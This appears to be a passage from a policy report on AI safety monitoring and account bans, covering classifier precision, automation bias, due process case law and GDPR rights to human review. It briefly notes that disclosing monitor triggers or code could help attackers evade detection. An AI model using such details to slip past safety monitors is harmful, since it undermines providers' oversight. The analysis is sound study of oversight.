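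Reversal rates would be even harder to interpret if the provider's employees could not see the monitored content. With no change in the detector's accuracy, the rate would be zero if they upheld every restriction by default and 100% if they lifted the restriction for everyone who complained.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Better evidence comes from people checking a sample of flags. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it performs, for a new classifier that looks for child abuse images no one has yet identified. Hash-matching cannot find these images. ROOST, which develops free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that this is the first model card for any classifier of this kind.

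OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because precision nearly doubles when the number of correct flags stays constant and the total nearly halves. But a doubling could take precision from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%, and people whose images were flagged would be far more likely to have been flagged wrongly in the first case.

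Companies that tested the classifier gave absolute figures. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Some of the images in the other 28% may have broken other rules. The video company invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This is a weaker measure of precision because a reviewer can find a violation and choose a milder response.

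Neither figure would necessarily hold on another platform. ROOST notes that the model card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, and the formula above shows how. If a classifier catches 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, its precision is 99% on a test set where half the images are abusive, but below 1% on a service where one upload in 10,000 is abusive. Readers therefore can't interpret an AI company's precision figure without knowing the share of abusive material in the sample.

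OpenAI also broke its results down by demographic group. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The lower detection rate leaves Black children less protected, but does not in itself put innocent users at risk. It also shows that an overall score can conceal large differences between groups. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for disclosing the gap, since no other developer of such classifiers has published comparable results.

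OpenAI gives an organisation free access to the classifier only if the organisation has a way for people to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, by contrast, is designed to keep the company's reviewers from seeing customers' text. The law on reporting child abuse images explains part of the difference. Another reason is that a business has no confidentiality interest in such images comparable to its interest in trade secrets.

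### The Meta bans of 2025 and 2026

Meta makes automated decisions about very large numbers of people and offers them little human help. In mid-2025, users in several countries lost Facebook and Instagram accounts in waves. Meta acknowledged a technical error that had affected some Facebook groups. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts the case of Madison Archer, an Australian beautician who posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta permanently disabled her business account for child sexual exploitation and refused her appeal. It restored the account and apologised only after ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, asked about it.

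In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would take on more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition for explanations and human review. Camille Hanson, who taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers, lost her accounts over alleged fraud. A week after she appealed, Meta told her she could not request another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost hers over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. In a case like Rodney's, the software may have judged the content correctly but punished the wrong person, a mistake that checking the content alone would not reveal.

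Meta replies that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It says its older tools banned the five accounts that the *New York Times* had asked about. The comparison with staff matters because an innocent person is better off with a good classifier than with a careless employee. But the 13% figure is hard to interpret without the human error rate, and it does not show whether the same tools can detect their own mistakes on appeal.

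Meta's other error statistics depend heavily on the denominator. SmarterArticles quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, who wrote in January 2025 that one or two of every ten removals "may have been mistakes". Meta's later reports put wrongly removed content below 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Meta says it halved its mistakes in the United States in early 2025, but Kaplan's estimate and the later figure could both be true without any improvement. If a company removes one post in 200 and 15% of those removals are wrong, it wrongly removes 0.075% of all posts. The share of all posts wrongly removed measures the risk to a typical post, but someone who has just lost an account needs to know the share of removals that are wrong.

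A single fault can also cause many errors at once. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives. OpenAI has had a similar problem but has not disclosed its scale. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked why the company was rejecting appeals after a reported bug. An apparent support reply confirmed that "a known issue" had wrongly deactivated some accounts. An appeals process that considers each case separately can easily miss such a fault, because every user describes the same symptom and none can see the others' cases.

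### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and finds that they assume an ability most people do not have. People often struggle to judge when an algorithm is wrong, and may override it when it is right. This challenges Archer's belief that a human reviewer would have seen at once that she had done nothing wrong, and the similar confidence behind the illustrative reviewer who clears 90% of wrong flags. Requiring oversight that people cannot provide can do harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and gives the agency an employee to blame. Green would make agencies show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval, before they use the algorithm.

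Experiments on *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a computer's suggestion, support the first part of that argument. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that usually warned them of important events, while others had only the instruments. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events.

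Professional training only partly protects reviewers from following wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

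A content reviewer who opens a conversation already labelled "high severity" is in a comparable position. If the label reduced the share of wrong flags the illustrative reviewer clears from 90% to 30%, about 700 innocent account holders would still face a restriction, and precision after review would be 12%. Time pressure could have the same effect. A provider could measure its reviewers' real success rate by mixing known false alarms into their queue and counting how many they clear.

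Green's evidence does not fully apply to flagged conversations, because much of it concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer of a flagged conversation can read what the person wrote. That should make the job easier, but a case at Google shows that reading it may not be enough.

### The father and the photographs

In February 2021, a San Francisco father noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and a doctor used them to diagnose an infection and prescribe antibiotics. The father's phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Kashmir Hill reported the case in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (*New York Times*, August 2022), which identified the father only as Mark.

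Google closed Mark's account and reported him. He lost his email, contacts and family photographs, and his phone number too, because Google was also his mobile provider. He explained the medical reason in an appeal, which Google rejected. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account, searched them and concluded that no crime had occurred. Mark sent Google the police report, but the company still refused to restore the account.

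Human reviewers also took part in this decision. Google told Hill that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found an older video in the account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Google considered a problem. The company stood by its decision. Its reviewers had looked at the images, but the images did not show that a nurse had asked for them, which was the fact that explained them. The police had far more material and reached a different conclusion. Google did not change its decision even after it had the police finding, so better information helps only if someone has the authority and the willingness to act on it.

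There is good evidence that human reviewers sometimes supply context a classifier lacks. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records, and could notice when the score did not fit that information.

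The hotline staff had separate information to check against the computer's suggestion, while the students and radiologists had far less. For account restrictions, who reviews the decision therefore matters at least as much as whether anyone does. The laboratory's biosafety officer has separate information. A provider's employee with access to the conversation would know less but could ask, while one who sees only the safety signal has every reason to defer to it.

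## Due process and decisions made on secret evidence

For decades, courts have heard complaints like the laboratory's from people who lost an income, a job or the ability to fly because a government relied on material they could not examine. Courts apply the principle of *due process*, which requires the state to follow a fair procedure when it takes something important from someone. At a minimum, the person must learn the case against them and have a real chance to answer it.

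One reason for the requirement is accuracy, since the affected person often knows something the file omits. The San Francisco father, for example, knew that a nurse had asked for the photographs. Another reason is respect. Officials who have to give reasons and listen treat the person as entitled to an answer, even if the answer is no. An appeals officer who listens courteously but cannot check anything may show respect, but is unlikely to correct a mistake.

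### The balance in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The leading American due process test comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it believed his disability had ended. He replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. When the payments stopped, he sued. He wanted an oral hearing before the cut-off, a right the Court had granted to welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

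To decide how much procedure is due, a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the government's interest. In assessing the risk of error, the court considers how likely the existing procedure is to wrongly deprive someone of the private interest and how much an additional or substitute safeguard would probably help. The government's interest includes the money and staff time that the safeguard would require.

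The Court ruled against Eldridge. It accepted that workers whose benefits were wrongly terminated could suffer, because a full review took more than a year. But disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and a worker who eventually won received back pay. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. On the risk of error, the majority thought oral testimony would add little to written medical reports. It also feared the cost of holding hearings on demand and paying ineligible people while they waited.

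The majority in Mathews v. Eldridge relied heavily on a safeguard that Eldridge already had. The agency had told him its reasons, and the rules entitled him to a summary of the evidence and let his representative see everything the agency had relied on, so he could address the points that mattered in his reply. A written procedure was adequate partly because of this access, so the case offers little support for a written appeal when either the appellant or the person deciding the appeal cannot see the file.

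The parties also argued over reversal rates, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on the denominator. The U.S. Supreme Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive. Claimants could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the agency had misjudged the evidence it had at the time. The reversals in Anthropic's appeal figures may likewise reflect new evidence rather than mistakes in the original decisions.

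### When a private company's decision involves the state

The Constitution's due process clauses bind federal, state and local government, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft when they enforce their own terms. The laboratory can use the three factors as a standard of fairness, but it could not ordinarily sue a provider for failing to meet them.

Government involvement can make a private provider's decision subject to constitutional due process. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court said that a private body counts as a state actor only in limited circumstances. These include performing a traditional and exclusive government function, being compelled by the government to take a particular action, and acting jointly with the government. Running an AI model is not a traditional government function. But if a federal agency ordered the provider to cut off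 the laboratory, or helped choose which customers to cut off, the laboratory would have a much stronger constitutional claim.

A duty to report is weaker evidence of state control. Federal law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material but does not require providers to search for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court treated searches by Yahoo and Facebook as private action.

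The state may also be the customer. If the laboratory belongs to a public university that dismisses a tenured researcher because of the flag, the university owes that researcher due process even though the flag came from a private company's software.

### The laboratory's case under the three factors

The restriction stops every researcher in the laboratory, including those whose work had nothing to do with the flag, and the label suggests weapons development. An AI account is not a subsistence income, and the laboratory may be able to switch to another provider. But Eldridge could have recovered his missed payments if he had won, while restoring the laboratory's access would not make up for a lost month of experiments or a missed grant deadline.

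The risk of error could be very high. In the invented example in the previous section, 91% of flags were wrong, and virology laboratories were 200 times as likely to be flagged as the average innocent customer. Under *Mathews*, courts look at the general run of cases rather than rare exceptions, so a provider with a better detector might defend its average accuracy. The laboratory could reply that the Court separated disability claims from welfare claims because they involved different evidence. A provider has at least as much reason to consider virologists separately from novelists.

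As a safeguard, asking another employee to look at the same two fields would add almost nothing. The 30-day retention rule that Axios contrasted with OpenAI's design would let a reviewer read the exchange, but it would require storing every customer's conversations, including those of the great majority who are never flagged. Telling the laboratory which requests caused the flag would be less burdensome and probably more useful.

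The provider's need to stop a dangerous project quickly, its staff costs and its promise of confidentiality weigh against human review. In Eldridge's case, the claimant wanted the safeguard and the government would have paid for it. Here, much of the burden of letting somebody read the conversation falls on the claimant, because the conversation contains the claimant's secrets. The laboratory can accept that burden by disclosing the exchange, although it may need permission if the exchange also contains a hospital partner's patient data.

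Weighed together, the factors favour the provider telling the laboratory which requests are in question and hearing its answer before restricting the account, unless the flag suggests imminent danger. In that case, the provider could restrict the account first and hear the laboratory promptly afterwards, as courts sometimes allow governments to do in emergencies. The factors do not clearly require an employee to read every flagged conversation.

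### Counting the errors a fix would prevent

That weighing considers one laboratory at a time, so it may undervalue an expensive investigation of the monitoring software. The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), identified this problem in American government systems that cut off benefits, pursued parents for child support and kept people off aeroplanes. Having an expert analyse a program may cost far more than any one claimant has at stake, so a court applying the usual balance will probably refuse to order the work. Once the expert has found a fault, however, it can be corrected in every later case at almost no cost, and a court that considers a single case leaves out most of that benefit.

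Suppose an investigation costs $200,000 and a wrongful restriction costs a laboratory $20,000. No sensible court would order the investigation for one laboratory, but if it exposed a fault that would otherwise lock out 100 laboratories in the next year, it would save them $2 million. The argument for investigating is strongest for the hand-written rules Citron studied, because a programmer can often fix them by correcting one line. A classifier learns its behaviour from examples, and retraining it to spare virologists might cause new mistakes elsewhere.

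Citron also found that programmers changed the law while translating it into code. Colorado's benefits system asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. It also applied unlawful income limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. An AI provider's published usage policy can differ from its monitoring in the same way, because the classifier's flagging threshold is the rule applied to customers in practice.

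Missed threats are also more likely to get attention than false alarms. If a terrorist boards a plane, officials will study why the screening failed, but Citron doubted that they would do so after the system wrongly flagged a four-year-old child. The same is true of AI monitoring, where a missed attack may leave a victim and prompt an investigation, but nobody at the provider can check a complaint from a wrongly restricted laboratory.

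She proposed that agencies keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and test their software on invented cases with known correct answers. Officials who hear appeals would learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they had relied on the computer. For monitoring that staff cannot access, an audit trail could record the classifier's version, its threshold and the requests it considered, and the customer could keep the part that reveals content. Her proposal to publish source code is harder to apply to such monitoring, because publication would help people evade it. She allowed this kind of exception for the no-fly list.

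### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal court considered a secret algorithm in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). Between 2011 and 2015, the district rated teachers partly with software from a private company, SAS, that compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the statewide average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract.

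SAS treated its method as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them even with far more access than a teacher would get. The district admitted that mistakes could occur but would not promptly correct one, because doing so would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

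The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods and a chance to question its director did not make up for the missing samples. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger argument, since drug tests are routine while experts still disputed whether software could measure good teaching.

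The district argued that the Constitution did not entitle teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets. Smith agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but concluded that the proper remedy was to overturn a dismissal policy that depended on those secrets. By the same reasoning, a provider that has promised not to read its customers' conversations can keep that promise and accept limits on what it does with a flag it cannot verify.

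The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas was not a final judgment. It allowed only the procedural claim to continue and rejected the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools. Liana Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the parties settled that October. According to the national teachers' union, AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge.

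### A right to contest and a right to a human decision

The Houston settlement protected the teachers' ability to challenge a score but did not require a person to calculate it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) argue for a general right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They observe that recent American proposals focus on governing whole AI systems, often before anyone uses them, and they want an individual right as well. A precise rule might give the laboratory ten days to respond to a challenge, while a looser standard might promise the customer only a fair opportunity to make one. A law could also go beyond procedure and specify when the customer must win.

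A customer might sign away such a right. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) opposes letting contracts gradually replace ordinary adjudication with automated decisions, and argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even for a promised overall benefit. A bank that negotiates for zero data retention can protect its own interests, but a patient who types symptoms into a hospital's chatbot had no part in negotiating the arrangement and may not know it exists.

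Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, focuses on decisions by the state and rejects a general right to have a human make them. He argues that courts promise a process with an acceptable error rate, not a correct answer in every case, and that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. Flint, Michigan, gave in to public pressure and abandoned a successful program for locating defective water pipes, and the people who then chose where to look found far fewer of them.

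Huq also doubts that personal participation has enough value in itself to justify the right. American law, for example, protects a criminal defendant's choice of lawyer, who usually speaks for the defendant. He accepts that machines may concentrate power in governments and large companies, but thinks individuals could do little about this by demanding human decisions one at a time. He would instead consider a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require at least that the tool not rest on flawed training data and that it meet common industry performance standards.

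Parts of Huq's argument fit AI monitoring poorly. He limits machine decisions to questions with enough historical data and a measurable outcome, and excludes those with an ethical component. Attempts to build biological weapons are rare, and a provider that cannot read the conversations may never learn which flags were correct. Deciding whether an experiment is an acceptable risk may also require ethical judgement. Huq wrote that there was no strong evidence of automation bias with machine learning. The 2023 mammography experiment has since provided some, which weakens his case for machине decisions but equally supports his broader doubt about human review.

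Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* points out that people can respond to an argument that a program did not anticipate, but that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to increase mistakes. A right to contest avoids part of this dilemma if a person reviews the decision only when the customer has new information. The laboratory, for example, could provide the approved protocol for its experiment, which might not have been in the conversation the classifier processed.

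### When the state keeps its evidence secret

In Houston, secrecy protected a company's commercial interests. Governments in terrorism cases argue that disclosure could expose an informant or a surveillance method, and courts have had to decide how much a suspect must still be told.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain detained foreign nationals whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport. The tribunal that heard their appeals could rely on *closed material*, which the government withheld from the detainees and their own lawyers. A security-cleared lawyer, called a *special advocate*, could read this material and argue for the detainee, but could not normally discuss the case with him after reading it.

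In *A and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that the special advocate procedure was fair only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. An allegation that he had met named suspects at particular times and places could be enough. In one man's case, the government disclosed that large sums had passed through his bank account but withheld the evidence that supposedly linked the money to terrorism. The court found a violation because he could not effectively answer the accusation.

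Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, the House of Lords applied the same rule to control orders, which could confine a suspect to his home for much of the day. The government had to give the suspect the *gist* of its case, meaning enough about the allegations for him to reply effectively, but it could withhold details and sources. The judges refused to make an exception for evidence so strong that a reply would seem pointless.

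British courts do not always require the state to disclose the gist of secret evidence. In *Tariq v. Home Office* (2011), the UK Supreme Court did not require it for an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. Losing an AI account is closer to his situation than to detention, so a provider that withheld the gist would not necessarily fall below the standard British courts apply to the state.

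The American no-fly list was a more extreme case. Travellers who complained received letters that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on it. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon applied the *Mathews* balance and held this complaints procedure unconstitutional. Citron had expected the balance to work against the travellers, because courts would give great weight to national security and the cost of experts. The judge ordered the government to tell the 13 plaintiffs whether they were on the list and to give those on it reasons they could answer, for example in an unclassified summary. She did not give them access to the screening software. A federal appeals court upheld the revised procedure in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), even though the government still withheld some of its reasons and evidence.

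*Kadi II* (2013), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is closer to the laboratory's case. The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Commission relied on the committee's summary of reasons. The court found most of those reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer. He had answered them in detail, and the EU authorities produced no evidence to support them. The court held that the authorities had to substantiate at least one reason sufficient to justify the freeze, and that Kadi did not have to prove his innocence. If an authority would not show the court its evidence, the judges had to decide on the material they had.

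### When the decision-maker cannot see the evidence

In the usual secret-evidence case, the official has read the file and the affected person has not. When an automated system monitors conversations that staff cannot read, the affected person may have a record of the conversation, while the official has only the system's label for it.

| Dispute | What the affected person could see | What the decision-maker could see |
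|---|---|---|
| *A* and *AF (No 3)* | Some allegations; a special advocate saw the closed material | Open and closed evidence |
| *Latif* | Often not even confirmation of being listed | The intelligence behind the listing |
| *Kadi II* | A summary of reasons | The same summary, with no supporting evidence produced in court |
| Houston teachers | A score and a general description of the method | The score, but not the vendor's method |
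| The laboratory | Its own records, if it kept them, and any full alert | Category and severity |

The reversal is incomplete. The laboratory can read the conversation but does not know why the classifier flagged it, while the provider, which controls the classifier, cannot read the conversation. Neither can test the flag without the other's help.

The duty to disclose the gist still applies and is easier to satisfy. A list of request times and identifiers would let the laboratory find the relevant exchanges without revealing their content to the provider's staff. There is little of the usual risk of exposing a confidential source, since the laboratory's own researchers wrote the requests. A real attacker could still use the list to learn what triggers the monitor. The distinction in *AF (No 3)* between allegations and sources offers a compromise: the provider identifies the requests but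 withholds the classifier's scores and thresholds.

Special advocates lose much of their original purpose, because the laboratory can read its own conversations without a cleared lawyer. They would still help a doctoral student whose employer refuses to release the logs, or a customer whose flag depended partly on someone else's account. But the provider now needs an intermediary who could read the exchange and report only whether it supported the flag. Unlike a British special advocate, who usually cannot question the client after seeing the secret material, the intermediary could ask the researchers anything about their own work and would need to withhold details only from the provider.

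Closed hearings also make little sense when the excluded person wrote the evidence. Being able to test the evidence is still just as important, and deletion can make that impossible. If neither side has kept the exchange, the laboratory is in much the same position as the air traffic controllers whose samples no longer existed. A customer that asked for deletion has less cause to complain than the controllers did, but its end users may never have had a choice about it.

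Under *Kadi II*, an unsupported accusation cannot defeat a detailed answer. This rule would help an honest laboratory most, but it would also help a dishonest one that can write a convincing answer, because the provider, unlike a government withholding an intelligence file, has no further evidence to produce. The burden of proof is therefore harder to assign here than it was in Kadi's case.

In terrorism cases, courts worry that the government will show them a selective file. Here the roles are reversed, and the suspect could hand over three innocent exchanges and leave out an incriminating fourth. The monitoring system's encrypted copy, made before anyone had a reason to alter it, would be better evidence than a log the laboratory exported after losing its account.

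## Statutory rights to reasons and human review

Constitutional due process binds governments, so most people who lose an account need a statute that binds companies. The European Union has several such statutes, and Britain and California have their own. Most protect only individuals, which helps a private ChatGPT subscriber but not the virology laboratory. The few that also protect businesses mostly do not cover selling access to an AI model.

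### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) controls the use of personal data in the EU. It protects living people, so a company has no rights under it, although a freelancer does.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban, so the person does not have to object first. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about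 health or religion, a contract is not enough, and the company needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A single refused request would rarely affect anyone enough for Article 22 to apply, but a ban might. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities ask whether a decision changes a person's circumstances for a long time or excludes them from something important, such as a job or credit. The threshold is not very high in practice. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice treated the refusal of a phone contract worth about €10 a month as an Article 22 case.

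The Amsterdam District Court went further in *Mekić v. X* (2024), which concerned reduced visibility rather than a ban. Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, had posted about a European plan to scan messages for child abuse images. X's software linked the post to child exploitation, and the company made his account harder to find. The court held that this affected him significantly because he used the account for his work. A translator who relies on ChatGPT to earn a living would therefore have a good argument that a ban affected them significantly. The argument would be weaker for someone who uses it for recipes and can quickly switch to a competitor.

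The person also has to identify the right company. Under the GDPR, the *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and the *processor* handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a nurse uses a hospital's chatbot, the hospital is normally the controller and OpenAI its processor, so the nurse would complain to the hospital. But a provider that monitors conversations for its own safety purposes, and blocks a nurse on its own judgement, is no longer just following the hospital's instructions. The GDPR treats a processor as a controller if it starts to determine the purposes itself. On that reading, the nurse could bring an Article 22 claim against OpenAI too. OpenAI would find it hard to rely on the contract exception, because the nurse's contract is with the hospital.

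### Whether seeing the safety signal is enough

A provider can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. In a signal-only system, that person would be an employee who sees "biological, high severity" and clicks a button.

Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A provider can easily give an employee authority and training, but cannot give them access to the conversation, which is the most relevant data.

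The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined this kind of review in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said a specialist team had looked at the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown what those employees knew or how qualified they were, and that nobody had talked to the drivers. It concluded that the human contribution was little more than symbolic. Uber's staff could have opened the drivers' trip records, whereas an employee who sees only a category and a severity has no such records to check.

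In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court rejected this argument, which would have left the woman with nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A provider's employee who relies on an automated flag is in much the same position as the bank, so the flag could count as the decision even though a person formally approved the restriction.

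Providers can point out that the guidelines are not binding law and that "all the relevant data" could mean all the data the company holds. An employee may also have evidence from outside the conversation, such as the account's age, payment details that match those of a banned customer, or the customer's reply to a warning. If staff used such evidence to reject a third of all flags, it would be harder to claim that the software had decided than it was in *SCHUFA*, where the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. No European court appears to have ruled on a case where encryption prevents the reviewer from seeing the content, but the provider would probably lose if the reviewer had only the two fields.

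The provider could instead admit that the decision is automated and rely on its contract with the account holder. The person can then demand human intervention, which the GDPR requires the controller to provide. If the provider is the controller, one of its own employees would have to reconsider the ban, and a review by the hospital's security team would not be enough. The employee could reconsider the ban properly only if the account holder sent in the conversation.

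Meta has built a version of this into Incognito Chat, announced in May 2026, which extends Private Processing to whole conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Christakis and Swire (2026) explain in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that automated moderation continues inside the protected hardware, and a human can review a message only if the user reports it. Christakis had earlier proposed that confidential chatbots allow human review only in narrowly defined cases and with the user's consent. A user who challenges a restriction could give that consent, so privacy and Article 22 need not conflict.

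However, the user may have nothing left to hand over. Christakis and Swire note that an Incognito conversation disappears when the user leaves it. That protects the user from Meta and from anyone who later demands the records, but it also destroys evidence that could clear the user. If Meta ever linked restrictions to these conversations, it would have to let users save a flagged exchange before it disappeared.

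Sensitive data creates a separate problem that no appeal procedure can solve. Patients tell chatbots about their illnesses, and a classifier may use those details when it flags a conversation. If it does, the provider cannot rely on its contract to justify an automated ban. But if its staff cannot read the conversation, they may not know that it contained health data.

### Explaining a flag that nobody at the company can read

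Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of their data. If the company has made an automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* establishes how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A phone operator had rejected a customer, CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she might not pay. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, but the company did not have to describe every step. It might satisfy the duty by telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

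A provider could meet this duty without letting its staff read anything. The monitoring software could write the explanation and send it directly to the account holder, for example: "The system flagged four requests on 3 March about altering a virus. It would not have done so if they had concerned only published vaccine strains." The second sentence is harder to produce than the first. A credit score usually depends on a list of facts, such as income and missed payments, so a programmer can change one and recalculate. A language model responds to thousands of words at once, and the explanation it generates for a flag may be wrong. The provider could instead rerun the classifier on altered versions of the conversation inside the protected system, which would show which changes would have prevented the flag.

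Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or help people evade detection. The Court of Justice did not accept secrecy as a complete answer. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. This procedure suits a provider that wants to keep its thresholds secret, but it is less useful when the conversation itself is missing, because the provider cannot hand over text it cannot decrypt.

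The Amsterdam Court of Appeal also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to tell drivers nothing. It ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain how it used fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. A lower court later held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties because it had still not properly explained its decisions about two of the drivers.

Anonymity can defeat an access request. If a company can show that it cannot identify the person behind the data, Article 11 of the GDPR releases it from most requests unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible. WhatsApp's anonymous credentials have this effect. OpenAI's safety identifiers are less clear-cut, because a nurse's code counts as personal data in OpenAI's hands only if OpenAI has a realistic way to find out who the nurse is.

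### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. It would replace the opening of Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with rules on when companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, criticises this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

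The Commission's proposal would keep the same list of exceptions but make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a company has to consider whether a less intrusive method, most obviously a human decision, would work. Under the proposal, it could automate the decision even if a person could make it. A provider could then ban a subscriber automatically without having to explain why it had not employed reviewers. It would still have to offer human intervention afterwards, because the proposal does not change the paragraph that requires it.

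EU governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, have been more cautious about the wording than the substance. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), their first compromise appeared to drop the redesign of Article 22. A later draft of 22 June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to restore the "right not to be subject" to such decisions while keeping the broader contract exception. It adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

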